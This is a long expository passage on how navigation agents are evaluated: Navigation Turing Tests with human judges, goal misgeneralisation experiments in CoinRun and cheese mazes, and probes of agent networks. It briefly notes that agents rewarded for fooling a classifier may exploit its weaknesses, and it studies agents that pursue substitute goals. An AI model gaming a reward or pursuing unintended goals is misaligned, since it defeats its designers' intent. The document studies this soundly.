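Step counts, coin counts and trajectory distances capture only what researchers decided to measure. Someone watching a recording may notice other things, such as a camera that jerks from side to side or a character that scrapes along a wall. Some researchers therefore ask people to judge how human-like the movement in a recording looks. They define human-likeness by these judgements instead of by closeness to recorded human paths.

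### The Navigation Turing Test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge hold written conversations with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. Devlin and colleagues adapted this idea to movement in their Navigation Turing Test, in which judges watch the players but cannot interact with them.

The setting was a commercial video game with a map of about 500 by 320 metres. A player starts on an island, jumps across to the main map and travels to a target in one of 16 places. Seven people who knew the map well recorded 140 trips, with a small on-screen map showing where the target was. They steered with a mouse and keyboard, while the agents had eight actions: do nothing, go forward, or turn left or right by 30, 45 or 90 degrees.

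Both agents learned with PPO, with rewards for approaching and reaching the target, a small penalty for every step and a penalty for falling off the map. The *symbolic* agent received the target's direction and distance, its own position and the average depth of the scene in front of it. The *hybrid* agent also received a depth image of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers expected the hybrid agent to move more like a person because its input was closer to what people see.

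A trial has four steps.

1. The researchers choose a recording of a person and one of an agent travelling to the same target, so the destination gives nothing away.
2. They edit the clips. They hide the player's name, start each clip when the character lands on the main map, and cut the last one to three seconds of the human clips, because people stood still at the end while they stopped the recording.
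3. A judge watches the clips side by side and answers the question "Which video is more likely to be human?"
4. The judge explains the choice and rates its certainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

A judge's accuracy is the share of trials in which the judge picks the person. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, so accuracy should get closer to 0.5 as an agent becomes harder to tell from a person. Devlin and colleagues did not say how close accuracy had to be to 0.5 for an agent to pass.

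### The preferred agent was easier to catch

The 60 judges were employees who volunteered through internal mailing lists. In six trials, half of them compared people with the hybrid agent, and the other half compared people with the symbolic agent. Every judge also saw four pairs with one clip of each agent. All the judges in a group watched the same ten pairs.

| | Group that compared people with the hybrid | Group that compared people with the symbolic agent |
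|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at picking the person | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Average uncertainty (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Share choosing the hybrid over the symbolic agent | 0.78 | 0.62 |

When judges saw the two agents side by side, they more often thought the hybrid was the human. But they could also distinguish the hybrid from a real person more easily than they could the other agent.

If human-likeness were a single scale, the hybrid agent should not look more human than the symbolic agent and yet be easier to tell from a person. Judges may be using more than one quality. In an invented example, they score each clip out of ten for smoothness and for avoiding walls, then decide by whichever score differs more between the clips. A person scores 9 for both, the hybrid 3 for smoothness and 8 for avoiding walls, and the symbolic agent 5 and 4. The two agents differ more in avoiding walls, so the hybrid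 looks more human. Compared with a person, the hybrid falls short by six marks on smoothness, while the symbolic agent's largest shortfall is five, so the hybrid is easier to tell from a person.

One unusually difficult pair of clips in the symbolic group could also have produced the gap of 0.07, which amounts to less than half a trial per judge. The statistical test (p = 0.046) accounts for differences between judges but not between clips, and each group had only six human-agent pairs.

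The judges' answers may also have depended on what else they had watched. One group saw the hybrid in all ten trials, and the other saw the symbolic agent in all ten. In direct comparisons, the hybrid did better among the judges who had seen it every time. Devlin and colleagues think such an effect is possible because they had matched the clips of the two agents across the groups.

### Automatic judges

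Recruiting people to judge every new version of an agent is slow, so the researchers trained six classifiers to do it instead. They trained the classifiers on 100 trips by four of the players and 198 trips by agents, each labelled with who had really made it. They then tested the classifiers on the clips the human judges had seen, which came from three other players and a different saved version of each agent.

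The two best classifiers picked the person in 85 per cent of the human-agent pairs. For each pair, most judges had picked the person, so the classifiers agreed with the majority 85 per cent of the time. Both received only the player's position on the map. One of them classified each position separately, with no information about order, speed or direction, and then chose the clip with the larger share of human-looking positions. It cannot have detected jerky turns, so it must have relied on where people and agents went. A classifier can therefore agree with human judges while using quite different evidence.

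When both clips showed agents, the classifiers agreed with the majority of judges on only 23 to 53 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. There were only eight such pairs, but a poor result is to be expected because the training labels called both agents "agent" and so didn't teach the classifiers to score one above the other. The classifiers are therefore of little use to a developer who wants to know whether a new agent is more humanlike than the previous one. Devlin and colleagues also advise against rewarding agents for fooling a classifier, because an agent may learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses instead of moving more like a person.

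### An agent that passed

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, set out to build an agent that would pass the test in the same game. They watched recordings of the hybrid and symbolic agents and found three faults: the agents swung the camera or turned suddenly, often hit walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The new agent had the same inputs as the hybrid but received three extra penalties:

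- a penalty for any change of camera angle above a set threshold
- a penalty of 0.05 for hitting a wall
- a penalty of 0.01 for covering less than a set distance in one step.

Reaching the target earned 1 point, so twenty collisions would cancel the reward for arriving.

The researchers also increased the number of actions from 8 to 14, so the agent could now turn by 18, 36, 45, 54, 72 or 90 degrees in either direction. Finer turns can make a path smoother even if the agent has learned nothing new about navigation. If the target is 12 degrees to the right, a single turn toward it overshoots by 18 degrees for an agent whose smallest turn is 30 degrees, but by 6 degrees for one that can turn by 18.

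Judges recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the question "Which video navigates more like a human would in the real world?" Milani and colleagues wanted game characters that move convincingly, and did not aim to deceive players about who was controlling them. Each judge saw six pairs of videos, and every pair compared a person with the same agent.

The researchers also introduced a rule that an agent passes if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 0.5. To estimate how precise the median was, they used a program to draw a new group of the same size from the judges at random, allowing repeats, and calculate that group's median. The program did this 10,000 times, and the confidence interval is the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the results.

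| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | Failed |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 | Failed |
| Extra penalties and finer turns | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Passed |

The hybrid and symbolic agents had the same median, so the hybrid's disadvantage in the earlier test did not clearly reappear. Judges were again more certain of their answers about the hybrid. Milani and colleagues suggest that this was because its clips were longer, averaging 15.3 seconds compared with 8.3 for the symbolic agent, and so gave judges more evidence.

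### What judges looked for

The researchers sorted 395 of the judges' explanations by the qualities they mentioned. Smoothness was the most common, making up about 40 per cent of the qualities mentioned for the clip judges thought was human and about 49 per cent for the other clip. Judges also often mentioned whether the player seemed to have a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings.

Judges who were right at least five times out of six tended to describe smooth movement as human. Less accurate judges more often described it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an artificial player to move perfectly. Experience with video games did not predict accuracy.

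Judges also understood the question in different ways. Although it asked about the real world, in a sample of 53 explanations only two were clearly about walking in the real world, while 11 were about controlling a character in a game. The other 40 could have meant either. A judge's answer can depend on which meaning they have in mind. Sidestepping while facing forward is a common tactic among players but would look odd on a street, and one judge objected that a jump players make all the time would badly hurt a real person. The researchers suspect they steered people towards the game by first asking about their gaming experience.

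### How much the pass rule proves

With six trials, a judge can get only seven possible scores, so the median is a coarse measure. It stays at 0.50 until about half the judges get four or more pairs right. Suppose every judge has a 57 per cent chance of judging each pair correctly. About 48 per cent of them will get at least four right, so the median of a large group is still 0.50. But 92 judges give 552 answers, of which about 315 would be correct, compared with 276 from guessing. If the answers are independent, a simple test on this total would show that the judges did better than chance.

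The middle half of the judges in the study scored between 0.33 and 0.67. Guessing would produce the same range, but this doesn't mean that they were guessing. They may well have been close to chance, though the median doesn't show how close.

Judges' failure to beat chance also doesn't prove that an agent's movement is equivalent to a human's. A study with fewer judges has a wider interval, which is more likely to include 0.5, so an agent can pass more easily. Milani and colleagues reduced this worry by using more judges for the agent that passed. They also repeated the calculation with random groups of 50 of those judges, and the interval included 0.5 every time. A stricter rule would set a range in advance, say 0.45 to 0.55, and require the whole interval for the judges' average accuracy to lie inside it.

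An accuracy of 0.5 can hide a difference that every judge sees. If all the judges correctly pick the person in three pairs, but pick the agent in the other three because it moves more smoothly, every judge scores 0.5 and the agent passes with the narrowest possible interval. Something like this may have happened to some extent, since judges disagreed about whether smoothness was human or artificial. Results for each pair would help to show whether it did. Researchers could also tell judges the right answer after each trial. If accuracy then rose, the judges had been misreading a visible difference.

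The test also cannot show which change made the agent pass, because the penalties and the new actions were introduced together. To separate their effects, the researchers would need to test two more agents, one with the penalties and the old actions, and one with the new actions and the old reward.

### A humanlike style with an unknown strategy

By the end of training, all three agents took about 12 seconds on average to reach the target. The changes to the third agent therefore changed how it moved but had little effect on how quickly it reached the target.

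The resemblance to people came from the designers, who looked for behavior that seemed unhuman and removed it. The two agents rewarded only for reaching the target quickly and safely did not learn to move convincingly on their own. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the designers' changes worked, not that reinforcement learning tends to produce human movement.

Such a judgment is even weaker evidence about strategy. All three agents received the target's direction and distance, and none of the penalties concerned how to find a route. A judge who watches a few seconds of travel on a familiar map cannot tell whether the agent could manage without the direction signal, could find a way round a blocked passage, or would still go to the target if the target were moved. *Learning to Play* (2026) similarly argues that Turing tests in general measure whether people think a machine behaves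 like a human, not whether it behaves intelligently.

### Building human movements into the agent

Milani and colleagues had to identify each fault by eye and write a penalty for it. Guo and colleagues avoided this in November 2025 with *macro action quantisation*, which takes the style of movement from recordings of people. They tested it on hand manipulation, not navigation: besides hammering, their simulated hand had to open a door, turn a pen and move a ball. For their most successful agent, the method works like this:

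1. A program cuts the human recordings into overlapping segments of nine consecutive actions.
2. A network learns to represent all these segments with just 16 codes. Given a code and the current state of the hand and objects, it can produce nine actions that resemble a human segment.
3. The reinforcement learning agent chooses a code instead of a single action. The hand carries out all nine actions, and then the agent chooses again.

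Nineteen judges compared clips of people with clips of agents. They mistook the best of these agents for the person in 39 per cent of trials, and an agent trained with the same learning algorithm but without the human segments in 24 per cent. An agent indistinguishable from a person would reach 50 per cent.

The human segments lowered the average success rate over the four tasks from 68 to 52 per cent, partly because of the time limit. People had taken an average of 451 steps to hammer in the nail, but the agents were allowed only 200. When the researchers raised the limit to 450, the agent's success at hammering rose from 56 to 72 per cent.

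Luqman and colleagues published a hierarchical version in May 2026. Their most successful agent chooses among 64 finer codes, and the program converts each choice to the nearest of 16 broader ones before producing the movement. In a new test on the same four tasks, 22 judges mistook this agent for a person in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 37 per cent for the earlier method.

That improvement is too small to rely on. Each judge had 24 trials, and there were ten agents. If the trials were divided evenly, each agent appeared in about 53, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to about three trials. The 95 per cent interval around the new agent's 43 per cent would run from about 30 to 56. That range includes 50 per cent, so the agent would pass a rule like that of Milani and colleagues, but mainly because the sample is small. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs more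 judges and formal significance tests. They also chose each clip from an agent's five best runs out of 25, ranked by success and human-likeness, so the judges never saw a typical run.

Both groups also asked judges to choose between two clips, both of which could show agents. In the 2025 study, the best agent won 71 per cent of its comparisons and the human demonstrations won 74 per cent. The results were this close largely because the opponents were weak and included ordinary reinforcement learning agents that often moved strangely or failed. Luqman and colleagues left those agents out of their ranking, in which the 2025 method won only 48 per cent of its comparisons, its successor won 54 per cent and people won 71 per cent.

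Asking people whether these agents move like humans reveals little about what the agents learned through reinforcement learning. The short movements look human because they come from recordings of humans, and the agent has learned only which one to use next. A navigating agent built this way could turn and walk like a person but still choose routes that no person would take.

### Agents in three-dimensional games

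The closest test of a three-dimensional game agent trained on human play is in the slightly older *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024). Researchers trained a movement model on recordings of professionals playing a team shooting game. Evaluators then ranked videos of eight rounds, each recorded with human players and with three kinds of bot. The videos showed players through walls, so evaluators could judge how a whole team moved, not only how one character turned.

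As of 2026, researchers have usually tested agents for commercial games by what they achieve. *GTAGym* (2026) describes how other groups evaluated SIMA, Google DeepMind's instruction-following agent for three-dimensional worlds, and Lumine, which plays open-world games with a keyboard and mouse. Both evaluations involved human evaluators, but they measured whether the agent had completed its task. *Game2Player* (2026) compares the progress and success rates of its agents with those of 15 people new to the games.

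Other researchers still ask about human-likeness, but not about navigation alone. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), 94 people judged written sequences of behaviour and videos of generated body movements. They preferred the agent to real human behaviour 43.4 per cent of the time in one evaluation and 46.3 per cent in the other.

In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of agent instead of watching them. Nine said the most humanlike was the agent that combined a language model with reinforcement learning, five chose the one that used reinforcement learning alone, and one chose the hand-written program. However, none of the three scored above neutral for human-likeness. The players also gave different reasons from the people who had watched clips of navigation. They mentioned opponents that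 adapted to them, did several things at once or fetched health supplies when they were weak. These reasons concern tactics, which are easier to judge after playing against an agent than after watching it cross a map.

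## Changing the environment to find out what the agent pursues

To find out what an agent pursues, researchers separate the target from whatever usually goes with it, such as a fixed location, and see which of the two the agent follows. The detour tests on people and rats instead closed off routes and left the goal where it was.

### Two goals that earn the same reward

Suppose a maze has a single junction. The left branch ends in the top left corner and the right branch in the top right corner. During training, the cheese is always in the top right corner. The intended reward, R, is 1 for reaching the cheese. Another reward, R′, is 1 for reaching the top right corner.

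| Where the cheese is | Turn taken | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right, as in training | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Top right, as in training | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Top left | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Top left | Left | 1 | 0 |

As long as the cheese stays in the top right corner, R and R′ give every trip the same score, so more training episodes would not show which of them describes the agent better. Researchers could find out by moving the cheese to the top left. Moving it halfway along the right branch would not help, because an agent heading for the corner would pick it up on the way.

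In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022; first released in 2021) define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent trained to maximise a reward R earns little of it in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. R′ only describes the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the network need not represent such a goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never specify how little reward counts as low.

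A few training mazes with the cheese on the left may not be enough to ensure that the agent learns to follow the cheese. If these mazes make up a share α of the total, an agent that always goes to the top right corner averages 1 − α. With α at 0.01, it scores 0.99, while an agent that follows the cheese scores 1. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If training can stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting policy may pursue R′ everywhere. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often.

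### Moving the coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game, the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned points. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

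An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and found that their agents missed a visible coin less often. The coin may therefore have influenced them weakly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten seeds, then made the coin invisible to the trained agents. The average score hardly changed, so in their version the agents seem to have collected coins only by accident.

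Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. Agents that had always found the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. (Other researchers later examined the network of one such cheese-seeking agent directly.)

In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its position. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102). This counts as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow objects, and the training reward is equally consistent with both goals.

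The goal an agent learns can also be a step towards the intended reward. In a maze of keys and chests, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they tried to reach the keys shown in the corner of the screen, which they already had. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitute goals because these are easier to learn or come up more often than the intended reward.

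The change can be as simple as a longer episode. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters had been destroyed. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples.

### How much variety is enough?

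Two groups found that modest variety in training made CoinRun agents pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues saw a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level, and the agents could then handle coins placed anywhere.

The two experiments varied the coin's position in different ways. In the 2 per cent experiment, the coin was rarely moved from the end of the level, but when it was, it could be far away. Shah and colleagues placed it in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, so it was short of the end in about two-thirds of the levels but never far from it. Small displacements worked less well in the mazes. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite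 large.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the threshold more closely in three grid mazes, varying α from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents that had mostly seen cheese in the corner kept misgeneralising until about 10 per cent of the training levels had it elsewhere. The threshold was about the same in their version of keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese normally sat on a dish, 1 per cent was enough to make agents follow the cheese when the two were apart. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every environment.

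They also tested a way of making rare levels count for more, based on *regret*:

regret = best possible score − the agent's score

In the one-junction maze, an agent that always turns right has a regret of 0 when the cheese is on the right and 1 when it is on the left. A training program that keeps returning to high-regret levels will therefore put the cheese on the left far more often than chance would. All the regret-based methods produced agents that followed the cheese when only 1 per cent of the levels had it away from the corner.

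The most successful version worked in all three mazes at every α above zero. However, it used the exact best score for each level, which the researchers could calculate only because the mazes were simple. Versions that estimated the best score from past attempts were less reliable, and one of them did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels and a way to reach or create those levels.

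### A different goal, or confusion?

Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent that runs past a coin may have failed to recognise it, because the agent had only seen coins beside a wall. More generally, strange behaviour in an unfamiliar setting may be a sign of confusion rather than the pursuit of another goal. Several tests help to distinguish the two explanations.

Researchers can check which skills survive the change. Langosco and colleagues counted the levels where the agent died or got stuck separately from those where it missed the coin but reached the end. An agent that reaches the end can still get past obstacles, even if it misses the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their agents on the substitute reward, R′, and found that the agents with low scores for the cheese had high scores on R′.

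Researchers can also make different changes to the same environment, as Shah and colleagues did with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order it did not know. In training, a partner often showed it the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it became confused and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past all the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its past reward.

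A further change to the environment can distinguish between two candidates for R′. The CoinRun agents might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and all 114 times an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. But the value function, trained on the same experience, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy and the value function had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it would be misleading to say the whole system had learned a single goal.

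Langosco and colleagues also offer a calculation. It compares how probable a path, τ, is under two kinds of explanation:

P(τ, if goal-directed) = Σ P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(τ, if not) = Σ P(τ | d) × P(d)

The upper sum covers possible goals, and the lower one covers "devices", which are fixed rules for moving that serve no particular goal. If the upper sum is larger, the path looks goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old location, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. When a navigator had memorised one path and moved at random after starting from a new square, the probability was 0.07. The method classified these cases correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that the sums quickly become unmanageable in larger environments, and they did not apply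 it to CoinRun.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be *able* to do the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as able if it needs only a little extra training to do the task well. To test this in CoinRun, researchers could take an agent that ignores the coin and train it briefly on levels with the coin in random places. If it learned to collect the coin much faster than an untrained agent, it already had most of the necessary skills.

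None of these tests fully separates a wrong goal from a wrong belief. The agent that followed the misleading partner may have learned to follow partners for their own sake, or it may equally have learned to use them as a guide to the order, since they had always been reliable before. Similarly, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that when an agent plans by setting itself targets, false beliefs about which targets it can reach will lead it both to choose bad targets and to fail to reach them.

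### Unfamiliar kinds of map

An agent can also keep the right goal but lose the ability to reach it. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train simulated wheeled robots on four kinds of randomly generated map: open floors with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular passages, and mixed layouts such as warehouses. Each robot had a laser scanner and received the direction and distance of the goal. Some robots trained on one kind of map and others on all four. The researchers tested each policy on 1,000 maps of each kind and averaged the results over three seeds.

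| Trained on | Success on open floors | Success in mazes | Average over all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floors | 99.5% | 3.3% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Irregular passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 80.5% |
| Mixed layouts | 98.7% | 58.9% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 91.5% |

In mazes, the robots that had trained on open floors drove straight towards the goal and hit a wall in 96.7 per cent of trials. They are better described as heading for the right place but having not learned to get round long walls than as pursuing a substitute goal. The training reward did include a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the target, but a collision ended the trip with a penalty, so crashing would not have helped a robot whose goal was to get closer.

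Robots trained in mazes failed differently on open floors. With no walls nearby, they tended to overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out. Again, nothing suggests that they were pursuing any other location.

### Flipping a signal

Researchers can also keep the map the same and change one of the agent's inputs. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) trained agents in a corridor of seven squares with a key at the left end and a door at the right. An agent earned a reward for reaching the door with the key, and its inputs were its position and whether it had the key. In training, it always started near the left end, fetched the key and walked to the door. An agent following this route always has the key when it is in the right half of the corridor, so it can ignore that input there and rely on its position.

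To find out whether it did, Suau gave the policy the same position twice, once with the key and once without, and compared the probabilities of its actions. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(a) × log( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) is the probability of action a with the key and q(a) is its probability without. If the agent goes right with probability 0.9 in both cases, the divergence is 0. If it goes right with probability 0.9 with the key and 0.1 without, the divergence is about 1.76 (using natural logarithms). Repeating this at each square gives a map of where the key matters to the policy.

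The result depended on whether agents learned from each action's advantage, as is usual in PPO, or from the raw estimate of future reward. Agents that learned from advantages acted differently depending on whether they had the key. Those that learned from the raw estimate could come to ignore the key, and they did badly when they started next to the door without it. Suau explains that trying the door without the key has a raw value of 0, which leaves the policy unchanged. While the agent still moves at random, the same action has an advantage of about −0.7, which strongly discourages the agent from repeating it.

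But many PPO programs rescale the advantages within each batch, and in the corridor this rescaling removed the benefit. Agents trained with these programs may therefore be prone to the same habit, although Suau tested only three simple grids and makes no claim about complex environments.

The test shows exactly which input the policy depends on and where, but it doesn't identify a goal. An agent that pushes at the door without the key could be described as wanting to reach the door or as assuming it has the key. The flipped signal also mattered to the task, even though it was redundant on the usual route. Flipping a signal that never matters, such as the colour of the floor, would more clearly reveal inputs that an agent relies on by mistake.

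### Objects that agents passed but never sought

Telling the agent to find something new tests how much it learned about a place beyond what its old goals required. In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored mazes and ignored the food and water. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the food or water they needed. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

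In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a version of the experiment for artificial agents. Each grid maze contained 20 objects, and the agent could see only the 5 by 5 squares around it. During training, the researchers sent the agent to 15 of the objects, and it often passed the other five but never had to go to them. An object that was never a goal in one maze could be a goal in another.

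The agents did much worse with the five objects they had not been trained to find, whether they had learned by reinforcement or by imitating the best paths. Those that learned by reinforcement had also been trained to reconstruct what they saw, so a failure to perceive the objects does not fully explain their worse performance. Some of their successes probably came from wandering until they came across the object.

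The researchers then gave agents stored records of earlier trips that contained the relevant information. This helped considerably, but the agents still did much worse than with the familiar goals. The researchers chose the records, so the agents did not have to work out which memories were useful. In the reinforcement learning version, the records helped little unless each training episode had included several goals in the same maze.

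These agents received a clear instruction and had no competing goal, so their failures show that they lacked usable knowledge. The result also calls for caution in interpreting tests like CoinRun, because an agent that fails to go to a moved target may have learned to find only its usual destinations.

### People in the changed environment

People do well at a similar task. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025), about 100 people per experiment learned to reach certain objects in grid mazes and were then sent to objects they had never pursued. They consistently succeeded. Several learning algorithms designed to transfer knowledge between goals almost always failed, including one that treats every place it reaches as if it had been the goal.

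People also tended to reuse familiar paths. In one experiment, a shortcut reduced the best route from 61 steps to 55, but people partly reused an old path 63 per cent of the time. Carvalho and colleagues propose that people imagine trips to nearby objects while pursuing something else, and store the results. Their deep reinforcement learning agent, which does this, succeeded in 98 per cent of trials but reused old paths 99.5 per cent of the time. A program that planned each route with depth-first search reused them 39 per cent of the time, which is closer to the human figure. The new agent does account for people starting to move sooner on familiar paths, which a program that plans every trip afresh does not. Unlike people, however, it had a perfect model of the maze to use when imagining trips.

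These participants knew which object they had to find, so the experiment does not show how people resolve an ambiguous goal. Langosco, Shah, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues report results only for artificial agents. Without a human comparison, we cannot tell whether an agent generalized from its training in an unusual way or as most people would. If people who had earned points only for yellow lines also went for the yellow gem, the agent's choice would be a normal response to ambiguous training.

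People might not do what the designers intended either. In the game by Dubey and colleagues, the players who rushed to the princess missed the hidden rewards because they assumed a goal nobody had given them. A similar assumption would help people in CoinRun, since they know that coins in games are for collecting. A person who went straight to the moved coin would be using prior knowledge of coins, and might have learned no more from the training levels than the agent did.

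A fair experiment would replace the coin with an unfamiliar shape and let people learn what earns points from their score alone. The researchers would then move the shape and record where each person goes on the first changed level. Later levels would test something different, because a person who earns nothing will try something else, while the agent's weights are frozen. People would practice far less than the agent, but that would matter less than in other comparisons, because the goal is as ambiguous after twenty levels with the shape at the end as after twenty million. The longer training may still form a stronger habit.

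## Examining the network behind the behaviour

When an agent passes the cheese and continues to the corner, its path does not show whether its network detected the cheese. Researchers can investigate this by reading or changing the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation. These two kinds of experiment support different conclusions.

### Reading activations and changing them

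*Decoding* means predicting a fact about the agent's situation, such as its position, from its activations alone. Researchers record the activations and the position together, fit a formula that predicts position from activations, and test it on recordings they held back. If it predicts position better than chance, the activations contain information about position.

An *intervention* changes the network's activations while the agent is running, to see whether its behaviour changes too. Researchers may set some units to zero, which they call a *lesion*, or replace the activations with ones from a different situation.

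A network can contain information that the agent's policy does not use. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor ten metres long, with a lamp at the east end, and its network has two units. Unit A is 1 when the target is to the east and −1 when it is to the west. Unit B measures brightness, which rises steadily from 0 at the west end to 1 at the east end. The agent goes east when A is positive and west when A is negative. A researcher can multiply B by ten to get the agent's exact distance in metres from the west end. But setting B to zero does not change the agent's behaviour, because the policy depends only on A, whereas reversing the sign of A makes the agent turn round.

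Interventions can also mislead. A network may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy does no harm. Lesioning a unit by setting its activation to zero may also disrupt behaviour simply because the activation is never normally zero. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of lesioning other units, or replace the activation with one the network produced in another situation.

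The result of decoding also depends on the decoder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moves around a grid. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, a small neural network correctly identified what was on 75.7 per cent of the squares from the model's activations, compared with 39.1 per cent for a weighted sum of the activations. The model may store the layout in a complicated form, but a flexible decoder can also improve accuracy by combining information that the model never combines.

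### Units for arrows and units for pictures

Lan and colleagues trained agents to move through unfamiliar grids with arrows and pictures. Each agent had an LSTM with 100 units. They ran each agent 1,000 times in each of four grids, which differed in where two landmarks stood, and averaged each unit's activation on each square. They then tested whether the activation depended on the quarter of the grid, on being at or next to a landmark, or on both.

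Place alone affected 22.9 per cent of the units, landmarks alone affected 6.4 per cent, and both affected 65.8 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent responded reliably to neither. The group affected by both includes units whose response to a landmark changed with its location, and units on which place and landmarks each had a small, separate effect. The researchers smoothed the activations across neighbouring squares before testing them, which makes small effects more likely to count as significant.

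The researchers next looked for the units most closely tied to each kind of move. Before the agent acts, its network scores each of the four arrows and four pictures. For every unit, they calculated R², the share of the variation in these scores that the unit's activation accounts for. They called the ten units with the highest average R² for arrows "vector" units and the ten with the highest for pictures "transition" units. As a comparison, they used the ten units that accounted for the least variation in either set of scores.

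The article gives the size of these sets as ten in the main text and in the methods for choosing the units, but as 20 in a figure caption and in the description of the decoding. Ten is almost certainly right for the selection, because one statistical test covers 600 units, which is 20 agents times three sets of ten. The decoding may have used larger sets.

The researchers then set each group of units to zero in turn.

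- With only arrows available, agents did worst without their vector units.
- With only pictures available, they did worst without their transition units.
- With both available, losing either of these sets did more harm than losing the comparison units. Agents without vector units used arrows less, and agents without transition units used pictures less.

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. Losing the vector units harmed trips with arrows, but that result alone could mean that those units matter for everything or that trips with arrows are easier to disrupt. The opposite result for the transition units rules out both explanations. The agents' choices of arrows and pictures therefore depend on partly separate units. Their clicks could not have shown this, because a single set of units could have produced the same mix of arrows and pictures.

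The lesions don't show what the units calculate. Lan and colleagues chose units whose activations correlated with the scores for arrows or pictures, so disabling them was likely to affect those choices. A unit that calculates the direction of the goal would qualify as a vector unit, but so would one that merely raises the scores of the arrows when no picture is familiar. The comparison was also easy, because the researchers chose comparison units that had little relation to the output. Disabling ten random units whose activations vary just as much would be a harder test.

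Decoding the vector units gave better estimates of where the agent and the goal were, while decoding the transition units was better for telling whether a landmark or the goal was adjacent. One would expect this if the vector units help the agent keep a heading and the transition units help it use nearby objects. But in the one agent whose activations the researchers plotted, the comparison units also seemed to form maps of location, although losing such units did less harm. Like the brightness unit in the corridor, they contained more spatial information than their effect on behaviour would suggest.

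### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese-seeking networks from the research on goal misgeneralisation. The network has 3.5 million parameters and receives a picture of the whole maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

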